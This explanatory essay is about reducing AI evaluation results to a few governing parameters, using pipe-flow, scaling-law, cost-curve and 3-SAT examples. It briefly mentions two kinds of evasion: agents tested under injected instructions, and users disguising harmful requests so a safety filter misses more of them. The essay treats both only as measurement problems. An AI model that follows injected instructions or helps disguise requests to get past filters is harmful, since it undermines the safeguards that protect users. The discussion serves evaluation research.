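# Condensing AI evaluation results onto a few governing parameters

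## What does it mean to condense evaluation results onto one curve?

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system performs under stated conditions. Models come in several sizes, tasks differ in length and difficulty, testers can word the same request in many ways, and laboratories use different harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and scoring). Each setting under which someone tests a system is called an operating condition. Nobody tests all 10,000 combinations of even ten model sizes, ten task lengths, ten prompts and ten tool set-ups.

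Condensing the results means replacing that huge table with a few curves that relate a few combined quantities. For AI, researchers have proposed several such quantities, including training loss, scores for ability and difficulty, and task length relative to what an agent can usually manage. Engineers condensed results for water flowing in pipes this way in the nineteenth century, and pipe flow is still the clearest example of a reduction that works.

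### Water in pipes

The pressure that drives a fluid through a straight, smooth pipe depends on the fluid's speed U, the pipe's diameter D, and the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ (its internal friction). All four enter through one combination, the Reynolds number, Re = ρUD/μ, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscous friction. Room-temperature water flowing at 10 centimetres per second through a 1-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 1,000. The number is about the same for water at 1 centimetre per second in a 10-centimetre pipe, and for air at 15 centimetres per second in that wider pipe.

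The Reynolds number is a dimensionless quantity, meaning that its value does not depend on the units: metres and feet give the same 1,000. It is also a governing parameter, a quantity (often a combination of several conditions) that is enough to determine the result. The result needs rescaling too. Engineers use the friction factor, which is the pressure lost along one pipe diameter of length, divided by the kinetic energy in a unit volume of fluid. On a plot of friction factor against Reynolds number, all three flows above land on the same point. This falling together of results from different conditions, once their axes are rescaled, is a collapse, and the single curve they land on is the common curve. (For physical quantities, the Buckingham theorem gives the number of dimensionless quantities a problem needs.)

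In *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances* (1883), the engineer Osborne Reynolds reached the combination by argument before he had the data. He reasoned that mechanics has no absolute size or speed, so a pipe can only be wide in comparison with something else. He found the comparison in the equations of motion, which contain two kinds of term whose relative size depends on ρUD/μ. Then he ran water through two lead pipes, about 6 and 13 millimetres wide, and plotted the logarithm of pressure against the logarithm of speed. The two curves had the same shape: when he traced one and slid the tracing across the paper without turning it, it fitted the other almost exactly. The distance he had to slide it agreed, within the accuracy of the work, with the distance he could calculate from the pipes' diameters and the water's temperature. That agreement is much of the evidence for the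 combination, because anyone free to choose the shifts can make a lot of curves look alike.

For a harder test, Reynolds calculated where the curves should lie for pipes from 14 millimetres to half a metre across, and compared them with measurements published by the French engineer Henry Darcy. They agreed well, with one systematic exception. At high speeds, the pressure in Reynolds's lead pipes rose as the 1.722 power of speed, while in Darcy's cast iron it rose as the 1.92 power. Reynolds attributed the difference to the surface of the pipe, which his combination left out. Later measurements supported him. *Friction factor for turbulent flow in rough pipes from Heisenberg's closure hypothesis* (2009) describes how the friction factor in Johann Nikuradse's rough-pipe experiments stops falling at high Reynolds numbers and settles at a constant. Engineers therefore add a second governing parameter,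 the height of the roughness divided by the diameter, and draw one curve for each of its values.

Friction in a smooth pipe follows different laws in laminar and turbulent flow. For laminar flow, where the fluid moves in orderly layers, *Unified Friction Formulation from Laminar to Fully Rough Turbulent Flow* (2018) gives the friction factor as 64/Re, whatever the roughness. For turbulent flow, which is full of eddies, *Optimising branched fluidic networks* (2025) gives it as 0.3164/Re^(1/4), valid for Reynolds numbers between 3,000 and 100,000. Each kind of flow is a regime, a range of conditions in which the same parameters and the same law govern the result. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, the turbulent formula gives 0.032, five times the 0.0064 from the laminar formula, and no number of careful measurements below 2,000 would have revealed the difference.

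The Reynolds number alone also doesn't determine which law applies. Thermopedia puts the lower limit of the transition at about 2,000, but Reynolds himself saw flow stay laminar up to between 11,800 and 14,300, depending on how still the water was before it entered the tube. *Persistent Laminar Flow at Reynolds Numbers Exceeding 100,000* (2022) describes later experiments that kept flow laminar up to 100,100, in a line of work that needed pipes as long as 18 metres inside a bomb shelter to shut out disturbances. *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (2017) explains that laminar pipe flow withstands very small disturbances but becomes turbulent under large ones. Two identical pipes at a Reynolds number of 10,000 can therefore differ fivefold in friction if a disturbance has made the flow in one of them turbulent. The Reynolds number can be used to predict friction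 only within a regime, and only while the conditions it leaves out stay the same.

### An agent with a fixed chance of error

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, choosing actions and using tools. Suppose it fails each of n steps independently with probability p, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. It then succeeds with probability (1-p)^n. For small p, the logarithm of 1-p is close to -p, so the success rate is close to exp(-np), an approximation that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also uses for long agent tasks.

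With an error rate per step of p = 0.01 and a task of n = 100 steps, the exact success rate is 0.366. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it is 0.368. The second agent is ten times as reliable per step, but its task is ten times as long, so the success rates are nearly the same. The two conditions reduce to one governing parameter, np, which is the average number of errors a run would contain if it continued after each error. Like the Reynolds number, np barely depends on the choice of unit. Splitting each step in half doubles n and roughly halves p, so np stays about the same.

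The approximation becomes inaccurate when errors are common. For p = 0.5 and n = 2, np is still 1, but the success rate is 0.25 rather than the predicted e^-1 ≈ 0.37. Replacing np with -n ln(1-p) corrects this exactly, but the assumptions about the agent are harder to fix.

Equal risk is the least troublesome of these assumptions. If the steps of a task carry different known risks, their sum replaces np and little else changes. Differences in risk between tasks cause more trouble. Suppose half of a set of 100-step tasks carry no risk and the other half carry 0.02 per step. The average risk is still 0.01, but the average success rate is 57%, not 37%. Differences in difficulty among tasks with the same recorded length or label are called task heterogeneity.

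Results plotted against np, the number of steps times the error rate per step, won't fall on one curve if agents differ in how often they repair their errors. Suppose two agents both make errors at a rate of 0.01 per step. An agent that immediately notices and repairs nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.001, so it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. An agent that repairs nothing completes it 37% of the time. Both have the same np, so their results would sit one above the other on the plot. Putting them on one curve requires using the rate of unrepaired errors on the horizontal axis.

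*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subtasks fail independently when real agents do office-software jobs through programming interfaces. The benchmark includes single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks from the same simulated world. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average. If subtasks failed independently, it should have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. The gap was similar in the pooled results for 19 models on the nine full-length worlds that raised no doubts about the tasks, with 41.4% predicted and 74.4% observed.

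Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a chain is graded on its final subtask and on the earlier results that later work needs, so a nominal chain of 20 contains fewer than 20 chances to fail. In that case the formula would still hold, but with a smaller n. The second is that a model that handles the early part of a world well tends to handle the later part well too, in which case the formula would not hold.

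Even n is hard to define. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that one can measure a run's length in loop iterations, tool calls, tokens or hours, and that no single count defines a long task. They also note that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. An observer's count of n would then depend partly on p, whereas Reynolds could measure his pipes before running water through them.

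### Power laws and S-shaped curves

A few curve shapes recur in this subject. One is the power law, y = ax^b, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by k multiplies y by k^b. The turbulent friction formula is a power law with b = -1/4, so doubling the Reynolds number lowers the friction factor by 16% from any starting point in the regime where the formula holds. Studies of model size often look for power laws in the loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a fragment of text.

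Success rates cannot follow a rising power law for long, because they stop at 100%. Analysts therefore often convert a success rate s to its logit, ln(s/(1-s)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. A success rate of 90% has a logit of 2.2. If the logit rises in a straight line with some quantity x, the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In the simplest case, s = 1/(1+exp(-x)), so an x of 1 gives a success rate of 73%. Fitting a logistic curve to data usually means estimating its midpoint and steepness. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The 50% time horizon is the midpoint of such a curve.

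The choice of axis can create or remove a finding. In *APIFlow-Bench*, longer tasks widen the gap between the best and worst of the 19 models when it is measured in percentage points, from 19.8 on single subtasks to 29.1 on chains of 20, but narrow it on the logit scale, from 2.1 to 1.2. Most models score above 88% on the single subtasks, and near 100% a given difference in logits corresponds to fewer percentage points.

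### What a reduction is worth

If a reduction to the single parameter np is valid, testing ten well-spaced values of np can replace testing a hundred combinations of p and n. The reduction also lets evaluators predict results at untested settings. ThatsMaths' *Dynamic Similarity and the Reynolds Number* explains that this is why aircraft designers can learn from a scale model in a wind tunnel, at a fraction of the cost of a full-size prototype. Different test suites also become comparable, because a score on short, risky tasks and a score on long, safe ones would be two points on the same curve.

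A false reduction is worse than none because it gives people unwarranted confidence in predictions for untested cases. The independent-step formula would have led a company to reject GPT-5.5 for work that it completes more than twice as often as predicted. Overestimating performance is worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports runs of 16 models in simulated app environments with one added complication, such as an injected instruction, and with several at once. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching runs with a single complication. Some of these may be due to chance, since agents' behavior varies from run to run. Still, a safety team that tested each complication alone and added up the results could miss almost a fifth of the failures that occur when complications are combined.

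Whether to trust a curve that condenses evaluation results depends on whether the evidence shows that it fits the existing results, predicts results under new conditions, or reveals the mechanism behind them. People easily treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

Different curves can easily fit the same evaluation results. For example, exp(-np) can be compared with a logistic curve in the logarithm of np that has the same midpoint and the same slope there. For np between 0.3 and 2, the two curves differ by at most about five percentage points, while a success rate measured from fifty runs has a standard error of up to seven points. Data of that quality could therefore be reported as fitting either curve. At np = 5, the exponential gives a success rate of 0.7% and the logistic gives 6%.

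Testing a curve's predictions requires results that weren't used to fit it, preferably from well outside the fitted range. Reynolds used Darcy's results from half-metre pipes. For the independent-step formula, the longer chains in *APIFlow-Bench* provided the test. Chains of two subtasks alone would have seemed to confirm the formula, since the pooled success rate it predicted for them was within a tenth of a percentage point of the observed one. For chains of twenty, it was off by 33 points.

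Claims about mechanism are the hardest to support, and a curve can predict well without identifying the mechanism behind the results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about the hazard, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. In the np example the hazard is constant. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can look like a single hazard that falls as a task goes on, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain. Some analysts have fitted curves to agents' success rates across many tasks and concluded that the hazard does fall during a task, but one success rate for each task length cannot distinguish between these explanations, however smooth the curve.

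## When do several conditions reduce exactly to one parameter?

Some reductions need no curve fitting because they follow from units or from the algebra of a formula. An engineer can nearly derive the Reynolds number from units alone. Units are much less useful in AI, where the clearest exact reduction comes from rearranging the formula for the loss from a classifier's errors. An exact reduction can mislead only if one of its assumptions is false.

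### Counting dimensionless groups

The Buckingham pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in its best-known form in 1914, reduces the number of variables in a relation among physical quantities. If n quantities involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, the relation can be rewritten as one among n-k independent dimensionless groups. Each group is a product of powers of the quantities in which all the units cancel.

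Flow through a smooth pipe involves five quantities: the pressure lost per metre G, the speed U, the diameter D, the density ρ and the viscosity μ. Their units combine only mass, length and time, so they form 5-3 = 2 independent dimensionless groups. A group without G has the form ρ^a U^b D^c μ^d, with powers that make the units cancel. Mass requires a+d = 0, time requires b+d = 0, and length requires -3a+b+c-d = 0. Setting a = 1 gives b = 1, c = 1 and d = -1, which is the Reynolds number, and any other value of a gives a power of it. The second group must contain G, and the friction factor, GD/(½ρU²), meets that requirement. The friction factor must therefore be a function of the Reynolds number alone.

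Sonin's *The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis* (2001) starts from the same premise as Reynolds, that we can compare a length only with another length. We can measure length in pipe diameters, time in units of how long the fluid takes to travel one diameter, and mass in units of the mass of a cube of fluid one diameter wide. The diameter, speed and density then all equal 1, and the viscosity equals 1/Re. The choice of units doesn't affect the flow, so only 1/Re can distinguish one smooth pipe from another.

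Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, count the dimensionless groups for a generator in which an electrically conducting fluid flows through a square duct across a magnetic field. The six inputs are the duct's width, the pressure gradient, the field strength, and the fluid's density, viscosity and electrical resistivity. Electricity adds a fourth dimension to mass, length and time, so two groups describe the inputs.

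### What the theorem leaves open

The groups are not unique. Multiplying the friction factor by the square of the Reynolds number gives 2GD³ρ/μ², which is also dimensionless and no longer contains the speed. An engineer who knows a pump's pressure and wants to find the speed would prefer this group. The theorem also doesn't rank the groups by importance. When Cheng and colleagues searched 483 simulated flows for the combination that best predicted the generator's dimensionless speed, they found one equivalent to this group, with the duct's width in place of the diameter. The magnetic field and the resistivity hardly mattered over the range of the simulations, which can't be deduced from the units.

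The friction formulas for laminar and turbulent flow both satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't determine the curve either. Units can fix the curve's shape only when someone already knows which quantities to leave out. In laminar flow through a long straight pipe, the fluid moves parallel to the walls at a steady speed, so its inertia plays no part and density can be left out. The four remaining quantities involve three dimensions, so they form a single dimensionless group, GD²/(μU). With no other group to depend on, it must be constant, which makes the friction factor proportional to 1/Re. This result depends on knowing that density doesn't matter, which comes from mechanics. The value of the constant, 32, also has to come from the equations of motion or from an experiment.

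The list of relevant quantities is the theorem's weakest point, because the user has to supply it. For Darcy's cast-iron pipes, the list above leaves out wall roughness. Adding the roughness height gives six quantities and three groups. The counting was correct both times, and only measurement could show that the shorter list was wrong. Sonin warns that an incomplete list may destroy the analysis, whereas a superfluous quantity only complicates the result. The procedure in MIT's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* therefore ends by comparing the result with experimental data.

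### Tokens, parameters and minutes

AI researchers count tokens of text, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), training steps, minutes of human work, and FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Most of these quantities have their own unit, so few units cancel when the theorem is applied.

Suppose the loss depends only on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. If parameters and tokens are separate dimensions and the loss is dimensionless, three quantities and two dimensions leave one dimensionless group, which is the loss itself. The Buckingham pi theorem then implies that every model has the same loss. This is false, so the list must be missing a quantity measured in parameters and another measured in tokens. If we instead treat N and D as pure counts, all three quantities are already dimensionless, and the theorem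 doesn't remove any of them.

Researchers fill the gap with fitted constants. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that when training uses its compute C efficiently, the loss follows L = (C/C0)^(-b), with b about 0.05 and C0 about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The ratio C/C0 is a dimensionless group, but C0 depends on the unit of loss, because it is the compute at which the fitted curve would reach a loss of 1. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats. In bits, every loss would be about 1.44 times as large and, because the exponent is so small, C0 would be about 1,500 times as large.

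A laboratory can measure the viscosity of water without a pipe and then use it to predict the flow in any pipe, whereas C0 comes from the curve it rescales. Kaplan and colleagues note that their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) even fits benchmark results with a C0 that varies with the number of attempts a model gets at each problem.

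The units are also less stable than metres and seconds. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) notes that the same text contains a different number of tokens under a different vocabulary, and that models with larger vocabularies have a higher loss per token because each prediction is made from more possible tokens. Parameter counts depend on which parameters are included. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the later Chinchilla study of model size and training data included them.

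The Chinchilla rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio resembles a critical Reynolds number, but it divides two unlike quantities and its value comes from fitted constants. The Chinchilla formula models loss as a fixed minimum plus A/N^α for limited model size and B/D^β for limited data, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the two exponents are equal, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute occurs at D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35. If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes with the compute budget.

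Some relations between AI quantities follow from counting operations. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about two to produce each prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third. The relation does not predict how good the resulting model will be.

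The ratio of two quantities measured in the same unit stays the same when that unit changes. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 whether parameters are counted singly or in billions, provided that data and training time are not the bottleneck. Task length divided by time horizon is another such ratio, since both are measured in human minutes. If an agent's success depended only on task length and time horizon, it would have to depend on their ratio, but comparing units can't show whether success depends on anything else.

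Better theory could replace some of the fitting. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for training with limited data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The formula has no free parameters, and the paper reports a close match for models trained on two text datasets. This is closer to measuring viscosity separately instead of fitting it, though the information comes from language rather than units. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) applies dimensional reasoning inside networks, assigning units to a network's internal quantities to determine which ones it can add and which it must rescale first. This method is used to design networks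 and doesn't condense their test results.

### One number for class frequencies and error costs

A safety filter is a classifier that labels requests as harmful (positive) or harmless (negative). Its false negative rate, FNR, is the share of positives it misses, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of negatives it wrongly flags. The cost of these errors also depends on three conditions outside the classifier: the share of positives p(+), the cost of missing a positive C(-|+), and the cost of flagging a negative C(+|-). Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, call these class frequencies and costs the operating conditions.

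With p(-) = 1-p(+), the average cost per case is

FNR·p(+)·C(-|+) + FPR·p(-)·C(+|-).

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, divide this by the cost of getting every case wrong. The result, the normalised expected cost, runs from 0 to 1 and simplifies to

FNR·PC(+) + FPR·(1-PC(+)), where PC(+) = p(+)C(-|+) / [p(+)C(-|+) + p(-)C(+|-)].

All three outside conditions now enter through PC(+). This is partly because both costs are in the same currency, so only their ratio can affect a normalised result. The rest follows from algebra, since PC(+)/(1-PC(+)) equals the odds that a case is positive multiplied by the cost ratio. PC(+) therefore stays the same if positives become rarer and mistakes on them become proportionally more expensive.

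Take a filter with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%. In one setting, 1% of requests are harmful and missing one costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. In the other, half the requests are harmful and both mistakes cost the same. PC(+) is 0.5 in both. For 10,000 requests, with a false alarm costing one unit, the results are:

| | 1% positives, costs 99:1 | 50% positives, equal costs |
|---|---|---|
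| Positives missed | 20 | 1,000 |
| Negatives flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Total cost | 2,475 | 1,250 |
| Cost if every case were wrong | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| Normalised expected cost | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The normalised costs in the two settings are exactly equal, with no fitted constant and no assumption about how the filter works. But the filter's accuracy is 94.9% in the first setting and 87.5% in the second, and its total cost is about twice as high in the first. Drummond and Holte stress that their curve contains no information about absolute cost, which someone setting a budget would have to calculate separately.

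Each classifier's normalized expected cost, plotted against PC(+), is a straight line from its FPR on the left to its FNR on the right. Where two lines cross, the better classifier changes. On a set of Japanese credit applications, Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a much simpler rule that uses a single feature. The tree had the lower expected cost below a PC(+) of 0.445, and the simple rule had the lower expected cost above it. For any combination of class frequencies and misclassification costs, comparing PC(+) with 0.445 is therefore enough to choose between the two.

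The same plot shows when a classifier does worse than a trivial rule such as flagging nothing. That rule has a normalised cost of PC(+), since it misses every positive and makes no other mistake. If 1% of requests are harmful and both kinds of mistake cost the same, PC(+) is 0.01. The filter in the table then has a normalised cost of about 0.05, five times that of having no filter. Drummond and Holte found a similar problem when they approximately reproduced a published experiment on sonar data. One group of classifiers beat the trivial rules only for PC(+) between 0.28 and 0.75, a range that excluded two of the four cost ratios in the experiment.

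### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

Many classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the cases above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives, so two testers who choose different thresholds can report different error rates for the same classifier. Signal detection theory separates a classifier's ability to tell the classes apart from the choice of threshold.

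In its simplest version, the scores of negatives and positives follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, and the positives have a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d'. A tester can calculate it from one pair of error rates as d' = z(1-FNR) - z(FPR), where z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

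With d' = 2 and a threshold halfway between the means, both error rates are 16%. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the FPR to 2.3% but increases the FNR to 50%. On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. The formula correctly gives d' = 2 both times, because the model is no worse at telling the classes apart.

The results condense further if the operator sets the threshold to minimise cost, because d' and PC(+) then determine the normalised cost. The best threshold is ln((1-PC(+))/PC(+))/d' standard deviations above the midpoint, which is 2.3 for d' = 2 and PC(+) = 0.01. At that threshold the classifier catches only about a tenth of the positives. When positives are rare and both kinds of error cost the same, lowering the threshold would add more false alarms than correct detections.

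The formula for PC(+) holds for any distribution of scores, but d' requires both distributions to be normal with equal spread. Suppose the means are still two standard deviations of the negative scores apart, but the positive scores are twice as spread out. A threshold at the mean of the negatives then gives a d' of 1, the midpoint gives 1.5, and the mean of the positives gives 2. Calculating d' at several thresholds is therefore an easy way to check this assumption. If the values differ by more than chance allows, an evaluator can keep the whole ROC curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives flagged at every threshold.

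### When the error rates change

Drummond and Holte claim that a cost curve covers all class frequencies, meaning any share of positives, as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same. In AI tests, new users, prompts or tools can easily change that mix.

Suppose half the harmful requests in a test are blatant and half are disguised, and the filter misses 5% of the blatant ones and 35% of the disguised ones. Its overall FNR is then 20%, as in the table. After release, people learn to disguise their requests, and the disguised share rises to 90%. The filter hasn't changed, but its FNR is now 32%. If PC(+) remains 0.5 and the FPR remains 5%, the normalised cost is 0.185, while the line drawn from the test predicts 0.125. The two populations have the same PC(+) but different costs, so PC(+) alone no longer determines the cost. The cost formula still holds, but it needs the new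 error rates, which can't be read off the old line.

The cost model assigns one cost to each type of error, although missing a request for help with a weapon may do far more harm than missing an insult. It also reduces to a single number only when there are two classes. With three classes, there are six kinds of mistake, each with its own frequency and cost, and normalising the total leaves five independent numbers.

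A tester can sometimes repair the reduction by adding a parameter, as engineers did for rough pipes. If the filter's error rates on blatant and disguised requests are each stable, the tester can measure them separately and calculate the correct cost for any mixture of the two. The disguised share of harmful requests then becomes a second governing parameter alongside PC(+).

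## How can a claimed common curve be tested?

The reduction to PC(+) follows from algebra, so only its assumptions need checking. Most reductions proposed for AI rest instead on a collapse that someone has seen in a plot of results. Physicists have judged such plots for decades, and their experience suggests testing a claimed common curve in this order:

1. Name the variables and the rescaling, and count the numbers that the data will have to supply.
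2. Fit those numbers on part of the data.
3. Compare the spread between the rescaled curves with the spread between repeated runs under one condition.
4. Inspect the residuals, which are the gaps between the results and the common curve, for patterns.
5. Predict the results for conditions that the fit didn't use.
6. Refit on different ranges, to see whether the fitted numbers drift or the law changes.

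Repeated runs show how much disagreement to expect from chance. If a tester runs an agent 100 times under each condition and the success rate is near 50%, each measured rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so two conditions with the same true rate will typically differ by about seven. A gap of three points between rescaled curves is therefore no evidence against a common curve. With 10,000 runs per condition, the same gap would be strong evidence against one. Rescaled curves usually can't be expected to agree more closely than repeated runs do, although rescaled loss curves can agree more closely than repeated training runs.

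If the common curve is right, results should scatter above and below it with no pattern. If the longest tasks always land above it, the rescaling has probably left out something related to task length, even if every residual is smaller than its error bar.

A test of a claimed common curve should hold out all the data for some conditions, such as the largest model or the longest tasks. Points held out at random still have neighbours on both sides, and almost any smooth curve through those neighbours will predict them.

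### Rescaling the inputs, or the result as well

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two types of similarity, the property that lets different conditions share a curve. In type I similarity, some dimensionless groups stop mattering when they become very large or very small, and the result depends only on the rest. For example, friction in a rough pipe depends only on the roughness at high Reynolds numbers. In type II similarity, the inputs must be rescaled and the result must also be multiplied by a power of some variable. The Buckingham theorem doesn't give that power.

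The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, needs both kinds of rescaling. Below a critical temperature T_c most of the magnets line up, and above it they don't. *Bayesian Inference in the Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena* (Harada, 2011) analyses simulations of grids with different side lengths L. The Binder ratio, which describes the distribution of the total magnetisation, is dimensionless, so only its horizontal axis needs rescaling. Its values for every grid size fall on one curve when plotted against (1/T - 1/T_c)L, where T is the temperature. The magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation fluctuates, needs the same horizontal axis but must also be divided by L^(7/4). At the same rescaled temperature, doubling the side of the grid multiplies the susceptibility by about 3.4.

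The extra power usually has to be estimated from the data, which makes a type II collapse easier to obtain and therefore weaker evidence. This kind of collapse is also hard to apply to success rates, because all success curves that reach 100% have the same ceiling, and multiplying them by different factors would give them different ceilings.

### Random 3-SAT

Computer scientists test search algorithms, and more recently language models, on a puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula has N variables, each either true or false, and M clauses. Each clause is a condition on three variables, such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every clause. In random 3-SAT, a program picks the variables in each clause at random and negates each with probability one half.

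The most important parameter is a = M/N, the number of clauses per variable. As a increases, formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. This change happens somewhere above a = 4 and becomes more abrupt as N grows.

Kirkpatrick and Selman (1994), in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions*, analysed this change with finite-size scaling, a method that physicists use to infer the behavior of very large systems from the way results vary with size in small ones. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, give details of experiments carried out with Selman. They generated 10,000 random formulas for each data point, with up to 100 variables, and plotted the unsatisfiable fraction against a. The curves for different N crossed at nearly the same point. They then replaced the horizontal axis with

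y = N^(1/v) (a - a_c)/a_c.

The crossing point gave a_c = 4.17 ± 0.03, and matching the slopes of the curves gave v = 1.5 ± 0.1. With these values, the curves for all the sizes coincided. (*What makes a phase transition?* (2010) quotes the 1994 article's a_c as 4.15 ± 0.05.)

If the rescaling is correct, formulas with 100 variables and 430 clauses (a = 4.30) should be unsatisfiable as often as formulas with 20 variables and 91 clauses (a = 4.55), because both have y = 0.67.

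Using one rescaling for every N is a strict test because few numbers can be adjusted. An S-shaped curve has at least a midpoint and a steepness, so fitting six sizes separately would take at least twelve numbers, while the rescaling uses two. Every eightfold increase in N must narrow the transition to a quarter of its width, and the midpoint must approach a_c at the same rate. The curves must also have the same shape, since adjusting the two numbers can't change it.

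### Scoring the agreement

Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe their error bars as subjective, showing the range over which the fits looked best. In *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, Bhattacharjee and Seno measure the quality of a collapse with a number, P_b, instead of judging it by eye. They take the rescaled results for one system size as a reference curve and interpolate between its points. They then measure how far the results for the other sizes lie from that curve, wherever the ranges overlap. They repeat this with each size as the reference and average the distances. P_b is zero for a perfect collapse, and a computer can search for the exponents that minimize it. If P_b rises steeply on either side of the minimum, the data determine the exponents precisely.

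The search was tested on a model of a ferroelectric whose two scaling exponents are known to have magnitude 1. Using exact results for five system sizes, it recovered both exponents to within 2%, with a mismatch, P_b, of 0.057. With data generated from the limiting common curve instead, P_b fell to 0.0003. Neither data set contained noise. The mismatch was larger in the first test because small systems don't quite follow the law that holds for large ones.

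Unlike P_b, a related measure shows whether a mismatch is large compared with chance. *Critical quench dynamics of Wegner's $\mathbb{Z}_2$ gauge model* (2026) applies it to a model from physics. The measure squares the distance between each point and a curve estimated from the other sizes, divides by the combined error variance, and averages the results. A value near 1 means that the curves differ about as much as expected from their error bars.

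Harada's method assumes only that the common curve is smooth, so it doesn't require a formula for the curve. It searches for the rescaling that makes the observed results most probable. Harada tested it on the Ising model, whose critical temperature, T_c, is known exactly. Even without the 24 results closest to the transition, the estimate of 1/T_c from the other 62 was within 0.003% of the exact value.

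The same data show why the rescaling and the formula for the curve need separate tests. When Harada fitted a quadratic near the transition, he recovered the correct exponent, but the squared residuals were about three times as large as the noise would explain. Farther from the transition, the rescaled points still fell on a single curve, but the quadratic no longer fit it.

*SOC computer simulations* (2013) notes that when rescaled results collapse onto one curve, multiplying each result by any function of its rescaled input collapses them onto a different curve. Some of these versions spread the vertical axis over many more powers of ten, which makes small disagreements harder to see. An evaluator should therefore also plot the residuals.

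### Larger formulas

The 3-SAT collapse looked good, but v = 1.5 cannot be right for very large formulas. Wilson proves in *The empirical values of the critical k-SAT exponents are wrong* that v must be at least 2, if it has a definite value.

His proof uses clauses that contain a variable found nowhere else in the formula. Such a clause can never make the formula unsatisfiable, because setting that variable the right way satisfies it without affecting any other clause. These clauses make up a roughly constant share of a random formula, but their exact number varies by an amount proportional to √N. Two formulas with the same M can therefore differ by about that much in the number of clauses that can affect satisfiability, which widens the transition. Measured in clauses per variable, this widening shrinks as N^(-1/2). With v = 1.5, the width of the whole transition would shrink faster, as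 N^(-2/3), and would eventually be smaller than the widening from these clauses alone.

The proof is consistent with the original data. At N = 100, the minimum width it guarantees is less than a hundredth of a clause, while the unsatisfiable fraction takes about 17 clauses to rise from 35% to 65%. The exponent could describe formulas of up to 100 variables well and still be wrong for much larger ones, and no measure of how well the data collapsed could have shown this.

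Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, tested formulas with up to 375 variables, using four million formulas at each ratio for N from 100 to 200. They found that the width of the transition shrank as N^(-0.626). This exponent was closer than the earlier 0.667 to the proven limit of 0.5, but still above it. They concluded that even their formulas were too small to show the final law.

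Their data also allow a test of two old equations for the midpoint, the ratio at which half of all formulas are unsatisfiable. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the first from their common curve. The second is an earlier fit by Crawford and Auton, who assumed the correction was proportional to 1/N.

| N | 4.17 + 3.1/N^(2/3) | 4.24 + 6/N | Measured by Lundow and Markström |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.84 | 4.84 | |
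| 100 | 4.31 | 4.30 | 4.290 |
| 300 | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.262 |
| Unlimited | 4.17 | 4.24 | |

The two formulas agree to within about 1% between 10 and 100 variables, although they imply different exponents and limits. At 300 variables, the cruder formula is closer to the new measurement. The first formula differs from it by about 0.02, which is within the stated uncertainty in a_c but more than a hundred times the measurement's sampling error.

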